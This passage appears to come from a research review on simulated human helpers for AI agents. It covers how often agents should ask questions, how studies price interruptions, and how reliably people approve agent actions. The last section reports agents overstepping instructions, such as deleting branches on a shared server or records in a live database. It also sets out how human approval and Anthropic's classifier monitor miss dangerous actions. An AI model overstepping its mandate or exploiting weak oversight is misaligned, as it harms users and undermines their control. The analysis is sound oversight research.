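The researchers tested both methods on small grid maps. On one map, the agent saw only the 5×5 patch of cells around it and couldn't always tell where it was. There, HULA earned a higher return than the penalty-trained agents when it could make more than two and up to eight calls. On a map with traps, the two methods did about equally well. On a map with a risky shortcut, the penalty-trained agents did better because they had learned to head for places where they would call the expert. HULA, which had trained alone, usually avoided the shortcut. Its caution would probably be safer if the expert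 failed to respond.

An agent that is certain to fail has a variance of zero, so HULA would never ask for help, even though the agent needs it badly. Singi and colleagues argue that outside help is less useful when the outcome is certain, which makes sense only if the certain outcome is success.

In the tests where the agent can see its exact position, the expert's moves always work, while the agent moves in its chosen direction with a probability of only 0.45 and otherwise moves at random. Singi and colleagues say that an agent can easily learn the best moves on these maps by itself, so most of the benefit of calling the expert must come from the expert's reliable moves. Advice alone would add little, because the agent's own moves would still often fail. On the map where the agent has only a 5×5 view, the expert sees everything, which is closer to what a person watching from above could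 contribute.

*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (2025), a later paper by two members of the same team, applies the idea to robots that learn movements with diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The method estimates uncertainty from that process and again needs no operator during training. The researchers tested it on physical robots and in simulation.

### Three recent helpers

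Recent studies use language models to plan, and their simulated helpers vary more. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether robots avoid hazards while handling objects, and includes a help button among the available actions. In *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot assists a simulated household member over several days and can ask what the person is trying to do. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, trained a robot to search a home and ask a simulated user which object to fetch, then tested it with a real person.

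| Helper | What the helper sees | Can it be wrong? | Can it be late or absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: scripted help | Nothing, because the same predefined help follows every call | No | No |
| He and colleagues: simulated household member | Its own true intention and needs | No | No, but the robot has a daily limit on questions |
| Mi and colleagues: simulated user | The starting and desired positions of objects, and a text list of what the robot can see | Yes, 1 of 50 checked answers was wrong and 2 were incomplete | No |
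| Mi and colleagues: person helping a physical robot | The robot's camera view, past decisions and reasoning | Yes, but the researchers don't report how often | Yes, but the researchers don't report the waiting time |

### When calling for help costs as much as failing

ResponsibleRobotBench has 23 simulated tasks, such as watering a plant near a power strip, lighting a candle near flour and using a knife near a person's hand. In the candle task, for example, the robot should move the flour first. Zhang and colleagues count an episode as a safe success only if the robot completes the task and the final state meets the safety conditions. They then calculate a cost:

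cost = 100 × robot actions + 10,000 × help calls + 10,000 if the episode is not a safe success

Suppose a robot takes two actions to cut fruit unsafely beside a person. Its total penalty is 10,200, with 200 for the actions and 10,000 for the failure. If it calls for help once and then cuts the fruit safely, also in two actions, the total is again 10,200. A second call would nearly double it. By this measure, asking for help can at best score the same as failing, even though only the failure endangers a person. A fixed penalty for each call also ignores the value of information, meaning how much an answer improves the decision.

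On the two hazardous tasks involving people, GPT-4o never achieved a safe success without the help option. With it, the safe success rate was 88%, but the average cost rose from 10,200 to 10,750. A developer who looked only at cost would conclude that the robot did better without the help option.

Much of the increase came from repeated calls. In 100 episodes of the fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o called for help in 88 and went on to complete the task safely in 80. It made 168 calls, 80 of them repeats. Many of the episodes with repeated calls also included errors in planning the arm's movement, which the scripted help apparently didn't fix. In one episode of a knife-placing task, the robot asked for help seven times and still didn't finish.

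A real helper would probably get annoyed long before the seventh call, and might not come at all. All 80 safe successes in the fruit task followed a call for help. If the helper were absent in a tenth of these cases, safe successes would fall to about 72, unless the robot waited or asked again. The robot seems unlikely to wait, since GPT-4o cut the fruit without help in the other 12 episodes, even though it had recognized the hazard to the person.

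Zhang and colleagues also found that having a help option can improve results even when the robot doesn't use it. Qwen 7B's safe success rate on hazardous electrical tasks rose from 16% to 37% when help was available, though it never asked for any. GPT-4o mini never asked for help with the fruit and asked in fewer than 2% of episodes across seven tasks, but its safe success rate on the two tasks involving people rose from 0% to 44%. The longer list of actions may have prompted the models to plan differently. Whatever the reason, comparing a robot with and without the option doesn't isolate the value of the helper. Researchers could separate the effect of having the option from the effect of the help itself by including a help option that does nothing.

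### A household member who always knows what they want

In PACT, by He and colleagues, a robot works with a simulated person from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., in twelve hourly steps a day. The robot watches the person begin an activity, infers their overall intention and the specific help they need, and can ask about either before acting. A language model generates the person's intentions from a profile that includes personality traits, as well as the time of day, the surroundings and past behaviour.

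When the robot asks about the intention, the software replaces the robot's guess with the true intention. When it asks about the task, it receives the correct task, object or other requirement. The wording of the question makes no difference, as in the shopping test described earlier. Real people might say they hadn't decided yet or were busy.

The researchers tested several ways of deciding when to ask. Their main version uses reinforcement learning, with this reward at each decision:

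| Robot's choice | Robot would have been right alone | Robot would have been wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Asks | −c | 1 − c |

Here, c is the penalty for asking and p is the probability that the robot would be wrong alone. The expected reward is 1 − 2p for acting and p − c for asking, so the robot should ask when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty, it should act alone unless its chance of error exceeds one in three. Every needed question counts as a success because the answer is always right. If answers were sometimes wrong, asking would be worth less and the robot should ask less often.

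He and colleagues report that robots allowed to ask generally inferred intentions and tasks better than those that couldn't, especially when the person or the home changed between days. To account for the burden of asking, they introduced Clarification Utility:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot with 60% accuracy that asks no questions has a utility of 0.60. One that asks a question at every second step and reaches 80% accuracy has a lower utility, 0.53, and would need 90% accuracy to match the first robot. Every question counts the same, whether the person is reading or holding a pan of hot oil.

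PACT stores the person's answers in a history that it consults on later days, so a wrong answer on Monday could affect what the robot does on Thursday. The simulated household member never gives a wrong answer, so the reported accuracy is best read as what the robot could achieve if people always answered correctly.

He and colleagues defend their simulated people with evidence from COOPERA, the earlier project that developed them. Its researchers compared the simulated intentions with those that real people had reported over several days, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. With one program, simulated people matched to a real person's profile scored 0.81, compared with 0.52 for mismatched pairs and 0.55 for a generic prompt. In a separate user study, participants identified behaviour from the same simulated person 76.4% of the time.

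The comparison is good evidence that the simulated people have plausible routines, and it supports using them to test whether a robot can learn someone's habits. But it covers people's plans for the day, not how they answered a robot's questions.

### A user with blind spots, and a real one

Mi and colleagues gave their simulated user more human limitations. Gemini 3 Flash plays someone at home who wants an object moved and makes a vague request, such as to get an eating utensil from the sink. Its prompt includes where every object starts and where the target should end up, but it must pretend not to know the target's exact location and may name the target only after the robot reports seeing it.

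The simulated user follows the robot through text rather than video from its camera. After every action, the software describes what the robot did and which objects are now in view, such as "a pair of wooden chopsticks with red tips". If the robot asks which utensil to take, the user can then say it wants the chopsticks. The descriptions come from the simulator's records, so the user doesn't misidentify objects as a person watching a blurry video might. But a real person might say at the start that the chopsticks are in the sink, and the robot would have one less question to ask.

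The researchers trained an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that processes images and text, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with this simulated user. On 65 simulated tasks that required clarification, reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate from 36.9% to 56.9%. The best commercial model without this training reached 53.8%, which is two fewer tasks.

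They checked 50 of the simulated user's answers by hand and found 47 accurate and sufficient, 2 too vague and 1 wrong. They then ran the trained agent on 50 tasks with the simulated user and with a real person:

| | Simulated user | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Average words per answer | 30.2 | 4.3 |

The agent completed only two fewer tasks out of 50 when it got much shorter answers, which is encouraging for training on simulated users. Mi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers that didn't fully distinguish the target from similar objects. For example, "the white one" doesn't help much if there are two white mugs. But a difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and the test is too small to rule out a real gap of ten percentage points. It also used only one person, so it can't show how much helpers differ.

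Mi and colleagues then put the agent on a physical robot with two arms and ran 60 trials. It succeeded in 78.3% of trials overall and in 55% of those that required clarification. A person typed the answers while watching a screen that showed the robot's camera view, past decisions and reasoning. The researchers designed this display so that the person could act as an "oracle substitute". A user answering on a phone in the next room would have much less information.

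The robot asked an average of only 0.55 questions per clarification trial, so even if 5% of the answers had been wrong, they would have affected fewer than 3% of the trials. Not asking was probably a bigger problem, and even a perfect helper can't prevent it. In one simulated task, the user wanted a "timekeeping device" from a desk that held several, and the robot picked the wrong one without asking.

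Delays in the person's replies could matter more than errors. The researchers report that the language model used 68.4 seconds of computing time per trial, but not how long the robot waited for the person to type. They also didn't test what happens if nobody answers. Researchers could make the simulated user give wrong, slow or missing replies, as they can with simulated approvers of software actions, and see how quickly the success rate falls.

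## How do experiments price a question or an approval?

Any experiment that weighs success against the burden on a person has to set a penalty for each question or call for help, as ResponsibleRobotBench does, even if the penalty is zero. In decision theory, an agent should ask when the value of information is greater than this penalty, and otherwise act on what it already knows. The value of information is the average improvement in the decision over all the answers the person might give.

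### What an answer is worth

Suppose a traveller wants a flight "next Thursday". The agent estimates a 70% chance that she means Thursday of next week and a 30% chance that she means the coming Thursday. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent books without asking, it picks the more likely date, and the expected value is 0.7. If it asks and the traveller always answers correctly, the expected value is 1. Asking adds 0.3, so the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is less than that.

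Now suppose the traveller misreads the question 10% of the time and gives the wrong date. The agent gets the answer "next week" in 66% of cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and that answer is right 95% of the time. It gets "this week" in the other 34%, and that answer is right 79% of the time. The agent does best by following whichever answer it gets, which makes the date right 90% of the time, so the question is worth 0.2.

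If she is right only 70% of the time, the answer "this week" is no more likely to be right than wrong, so following it gains nothing and the question has no value.

| Answerer is right | Value if the agent starts 70% sure | Value if the agent starts 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

Using an oracle, a simulated human who always answers correctly, overstates the value of a question most, in relative terms, when the agent is already fairly sure. If 10% of the human's answers are wrong, a question loses a third of its value for an agent that is 70% sure and all of its value for one that is 90% sure.

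*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for an agent that must judge whether a user's preferences have changed or an attacker has planted the change. Asking is worthwhile whenever the cost of the question plus the answerer's error rate is lower than the agent's error rate without asking. In the flight example, the agent is wrong 30% of the time without asking. A question that costs 0.15 is therefore worth asking if the traveller answers wrongly 10% of the time (0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25), but not if she answers wrongly 20% of the time (0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35).

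These values assume that the agent knows how reliable the traveller is. An agent that had practised only with an oracle might believe every answer. If the traveller were right 60% of the time, that agent would book the right flight 60% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even if asking carried no penalty.

### Prices chosen by the researcher

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that makes this calculation before every question. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and predicts how a user with each intention would answer. It then revises its probabilities for each imagined answer. The value of a question is:

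value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected payoff after that answer) − (best expected payoff now)

The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each question, asks the question with the highest remaining value, and repeats until no question's value exceeds the penalty. The questions come from a prepared set and have yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which limits how many answers the agent has to imagine.

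The researchers tested the agent on flight recommendations, online shopping with missing details, and two versions of a guessing game. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a patient's conversation with a doctor for a payoff of 10. They compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until they reached a set level of confidence, and they tuned those agents separately for each penalty for asking a question. They report that their agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

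The researchers also varied the price on the guessing game, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its reward | Reward with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

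The new agent does better at the three lower prices and worse at the two higher ones. At 0.20 it does worse than an agent that never asks. If its estimates had been accurate, it would have stopped asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is consistent with this explanation.

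Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free because it needs no tuned confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide that a question carries a penalty of 0.05 and that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal. They also apply the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge simplifies how people experience the burden.

REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, penalizes message length instead. In its main experiments on ambiguous questions, the agent's messages carry no penalty up to 100 words, and the user's carry none up to 50. The penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. A perfect final answer is worth 1, so a 75-word reply from the user cancels half of what the user can gain. Short replies, like those a real person gave Mi and colleagues' agent, carry no penalty, even if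 each one interrupts another job.

The REVOIR paper scores each method as the correctness of its final answer minus a penalty, α, for each clarification, and varies α to check whether its conclusion depends on the size of the penalty. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR came first at every α above 0.008 and second when α was zero. This is more convincing than a result at a single α, but the researchers chose each method's best settings separately for each α. A developer who had to choose the settings in advance might see a smaller advantage.

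Another experiment let the user correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including the corrections, while every other method needed more.

Asking is worth less when mistakes can be corrected. In the flight example, suppose the traveller always notices a wrong date and loses 0.1 by changing it. Acting immediately is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so a perfect answer adds only 0.03. In a test that ends at the first mistake, the answer would still be worth 0.3. That overstates the value of asking about a draft email, which is easy to change, but is about right for a non-refundable ticket.

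### How people decide whether to ask

Researchers can also estimate the penalty for asking a question from people's own choices. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 participants situations such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks it has. The participant could list every drink, list only the cocktails, list only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. The bar had either four or eight drinks, and the customer was either equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one particular kind.

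With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they didn't know which kind the customer wanted. With only four, this uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything more often.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, the average loss from acting now rather than with full information. It equals the value of a perfect answer. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink and δ is the cost of listing everything, the regret is the smaller of the two. With invented numbers:

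| Situation | ε | δ | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer could want either, four drinks | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Customer could want either, eight drinks | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Customer almost certainly wants one kind, four drinks | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Customer almost certainly wants one kind, eight drinks | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Only the second situation gives much reason to ask. In the model, people are more likely to ask as regret rises, and c is the regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or not. This parameter acts as the price of a question, and the researchers estimated it, along with the other parameters, from the participants' choices.

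In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act when told, for example, to get a pot from the cabinet in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. The rating for asking was about 20 points out of 100 higher with two cabinets than with one. A third cabinet made no difference, although it raises the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two-thirds. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only 4.5 points.

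People's choices therefore depend on the same factors as the formula, but less precisely. A simulated user that asked or objected exactly in proportion to the stakes would be more consistent than these participants. The fitted penalty for asking is also of limited use, because it measures how reluctant people are to ask somebody else a question in an imagined scene, while an agent needs to know how much its user minds being asked.

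### Answers that arrive too late

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 84 LHAW tasks that had missing information. The agent could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information in a message that began like an afterthought from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had complete instructions from the start or never received the missing information.

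These are the results on MCP-Atlas, the benchmark where timing mattered most. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Complete from the start | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| The input, such as which data to use | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

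An answer about the goal is worth 0.38 at the 10% mark, 0.10 at 30% and 0.04 halfway through. If the penalty for a question is 0.05, it is worth asking at the 30% mark but not halfway through, even if the user always answers correctly.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until roughly halfway through a task, much longer than information about the goal. The MCP-Atlas figures support this only weakly. The gain from learning the input falls from 0.13 at the 10% mark to 0.03 at 30%, a proportional drop similar to that for the goal. Each row also includes only 5 to 28 cases for each type of information, so small differences may be noise.

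They also claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. That holds for late information about inputs, but not for constraints (rules the result must satisfy) on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Agents there succeeded in 56% of cases without the constraint, 81% when they learned it at the 10% mark and 68% when they learned it at the 90% mark.

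In a separate test, the researchers let three models decide whether and when to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first asking halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If answers lose value as quickly in these tasks as they do on MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often asked about the goal too late for the answer to help much.

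### Several agents waiting for one person

Gulati and colleagues deliver each answer at the chosen moment, but a real person may take time to reply. An agent could ask at the 10% mark and not hear back until the halfway point. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this delay for several agents that share one person.

In each period of the model, an agent can search its records for the missing information, work on parts of the task that don't depend on it, or wait. It can send a question at any point, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The researchers charge for each period a task remains unfinished, each search, each notification and each answer.

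In one of their examples, a period of delay, a notification and an answer cost 1 each, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available in half the periods. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and a single search settles whether they do. These are the expected total costs:

| What else the agent has to do | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
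|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent should search first if it has nothing else to do and ask first if it has other work, because it can keep working while the person answers but not while it searches. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, so a benchmark that simply penalized agents for each question would count the better policy for a busy agent as a fault.

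The advantage of asking first is small and depends on the invented penalties. If the penalty for a notification were more than 1.1 instead of 1, the agent with other work should also search first.

When several agents are waiting, answering one delays the others. Suppose two agents can't continue without an answer, and each period of delay costs 4 on one task and 1 on the other. If the person is available half the time, answering the more urgent question first makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2. Wang and colleagues calculate such costs for every pair of tasks and add them to each agent's own costs to decide who should search and whose question comes first.

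In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Much of this gain didn't come from accounting for the shared person, since the same policy without the pairwise costs did only 1.1% worse with three or four tasks. The gap grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks.

The researchers then had OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carry out purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a script answering for the person. Agents that always asked had an average cost of 13.4 when the script was available in every period, and between 42.1 and 46.6 when it was available in a quarter of the periods. This difference is much larger than the differences between the sensible policies, but a test with a stand-in that always replies at once would not show it.

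Wang and colleagues set the simulated person's availability themselves and didn't measure how quickly anyone replies to an agent. Their policy also needs a good estimate of that availability. When they underestimated it by 20 percentage points, the version without pairwise costs did slightly better. They point out that real people often check in, answer several questions together and leave, whereas their simulated person's availability in one period doesn't affect the next.

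### When should an agent stop for a check?

Researchers have measured how long people take to check an agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked how often an agent should stop so that its user can confirm the work so far. They are a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who ran the τ-bench study. Checking after every step is tedious, but an early mistake that nobody sees until the end can spoil everything after it.

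They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and converting invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same sequence:

1. Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: tell the agent what to change.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from the mistake onwards.

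The researchers turned this sequence into a model that measures cost in seconds. If the user last approved the work at step i and next checks it at step j, the expected time from i to the end of the task is:

time = confirm + Σ P(first mistake at step m) × (inspect steps i+1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j) + expected time for the rest

The sum covers every step m between i and j. A program works backwards from the last step, computing the best next checkpoint from each position, to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

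One of their tasks is an online shopping list with eight steps. The agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so it has a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce this to three steps and 60 seconds. If the first mistake is at step 8, the same check doesn't reduce the number of steps to redo, though the user has fewer steps to inspect.

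To test the schedule, the researchers recruited 48 real people to work with a simulated agent that had preset mistakes and speeds. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game called Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

| | Check only at the end | Model's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds |
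| Participants who preferred it | 7 of 48 | 39 of 48 |

Checkpoints reduced the time by an average of 13.5%, ranging from 7.5% for image editing to 17.4% for shopping. The location of the mistake mattered more than the type of task. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% to the time when it came late.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The main comparison appears to use only runs with a mistake, since each person did just one additional run without a mistake. Based on the researchers' accuracy figures, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and in those runs extra checks only add time. If the agent got 99% of steps right, 92% of eight-step tasks would have no mistakes.

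The conclusion also depends on whose time is counted. On average, people spent 32 seconds confirming and 22 seconds diagnosing, while the agent spent 196 seconds working. Checkpoints shortened diagnosis by only about 4 seconds and lengthened confirmation, so nearly all of the time saved came from the agent repeating less work. This helps someone who watches the agent, but someone who does other work in the meantime may care more about the extra interruptions.

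The time estimates are better grounded than the values the other studies assign to a question or an approval. The researchers measured how long confirmation and diagnosis took in a pilot with ten people, then updated the averages during the main study. They based the agent's accuracy on earlier runs, and its speed on those runs and published timings.

However, the model assumes that a user who checks always notices a mistake. Once the user approves a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct, and any later diagnosis starts from there. In the first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel choices that were arguably acceptable, but in the other three, people saw that something had gone wrong and couldn't find where it started. A missed mistake would make a checkpoint worse than no checkpoint, because the agent would build on the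 mistake and the user would later look for it in the wrong place.

Measuring only seconds also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. A wrong flight and a wrong grocery item might take equally long to redo, but the flight also involves a cancellation fee. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the measure, and requiring some checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

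### Putting the prices on one scale

These prices are in points, words or seconds, but several can be compared by dividing the price of a question by the value of success. None of the researchers based their prices on wages. The last two rows show the price a wage would imply if an answer takes 30 seconds and is paid at $20 an hour, the rate Zhou, Roy and colleagues paid their participants ($5 for about 15 minutes).

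| Source of the price | Price of one question or call | Value of success | Price as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, robot calling for help | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Dong and colleagues, guessing an animal | 0.01 to 0.20 | 1 | 1% to 20% |
| Dong and colleagues, diagnosing a disease | 0.01 to 0.20 | 10 | 0.1% to 2% |
| REVOIR, household tasks | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.05% |
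| 30 seconds at $20 an hour, $300 flight | $0.17 | $300 | 0.06% |
| 30 seconds at $20 an hour, $2 grocery item | $0.17 | $2 | 8% |

The highest share is 2,000 times the lowest. REVOIR uses a low share on the household tasks because the methods it was compared with ignored cost. The wage calculation shows that even one person's time can justify very different shares depending on what is at stake, so a question that is clearly worth asking about a flight may be a nuisance about a grocery item.

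A price based on wages also covers only the 30 seconds spent answering, and leaves out the time it takes to return to other work and the annoyance of a fifth question. Study participants are already at the screen with nothing else to do, so their measured times leave out the interruption and the wait before somebody notices the request.

An agent that learns from a penalty per question during training has the same problem, and its penalty is harder to change. When the penalty is an input to a calculation, as in Dong and colleagues' method, a developer can change it for each user. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.1 would normally need more training before it behaved as though the penalty were 0.01.

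Researchers can report the success rate separately from the number, length and timing of the interruptions, without choosing a single penalty for interrupting the user. Somebody booking flights and somebody buying groceries could then each decide how much the interruptions matter.

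## How reliably do people approve an AI agent's actions?

In the checkpoint model of Zhou, Roy and colleagues, people who check an agent's work always notice its mistakes. Approval gates also depend on people noticing mistakes. Researchers can measure how often people recognize and refuse a harmful request by slipping one in among ordinary ones. The largest such test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its standard mode at the time, Claude Code showed a permission prompt before running most commands, and the user approved or refused.

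### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They used Claude Code in an environment created only for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

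They refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also put the commands through the classifier behind its "auto mode", a language model that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
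|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands that the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six more, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were apparently hard for both the testers and the classifier to catch.

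Crude as it is, a script that accepts everything would have been a much closer stand-in for these testers than an oracle.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the command appeared at a random point, fatigue is the likely explanation. If it appeared after a set amount of time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic says only that the command appeared partway through. Anyone building a simulated approver that tires would need to know how much of the drop happens within one person.

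The company was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most subscribers. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how recognizable they were. The test setting could also have raised or lowered the catch rate. Testers who know they are being evaluated may read more carefully than they would at work, but these testers had no files of their own to lose, and a paid tester may mostly want to finish the session. The catch rate among developers working on their own projects could easily be half of 13.6%, or double. It would have to be more than six times 13.6% to match the classifier on these commands.

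### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through without reading. The experiment supports that view, but the approval rate alone doesn't. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts ask for something harmful. One user refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless commands that they didn't want. Another refuses 1 harmful command and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has one of 10%.

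The approval rate limits how often users can raise false alarms by refusing harmless actions. If users refuse 3% of all prompts and nearly all prompts are harmless, they can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones.

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, because they know the right answer. They also don't have to wait for harmful requests, which are rare, to turn up by chance. Anthropic planted only one per tester, so danger stayed rare and testers had little reason to start looking for it. The ordinary prompts in the same sessions could have provided a false-alarm rate, but the company didn't report how many of them the testers refused.

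*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms state how independently an AI agent works and back the statement with evidence. Under this draft, the statement fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". But a log with 97% approvals might come from an attentive employee who supervises a good agent. To tell whether the employee was attentive, the firm would need more evidence, such as the employee's responses to planted requests.

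Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, and suggests that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. This is plausible because plans come up less often and are easier to read than shell commands. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as a poor choice of library or a missing step, while a request to run the tests is rarely wrong. To compare how carefully people check plans and commands, a study would need to plant errors in both.

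Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people left on. Simulated approvers usually answer every request and never turn the prompts off, unlike many real users.

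### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier's 89% catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which the experiment doesn't provide. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives false-alarm rates for an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic ran that version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server.

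The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to lean towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked (false alarms) | Overstepping actions allowed (false accepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of 21 but more than doubled the number of harmful actions let through. The final catch rate, 83%, comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

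The low false-alarm rate makes it unlikely that the classifier reached 89% by blocking almost everything. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's environment, after the safety organization Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The August post doesn't report how this change affected false alarms.

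Anthropic wrote in the earlier post that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people are that careful, but it doesn't show how well a determined reviewer could do. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A language model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more minor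 incidents in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions there, even if it happened just as often.

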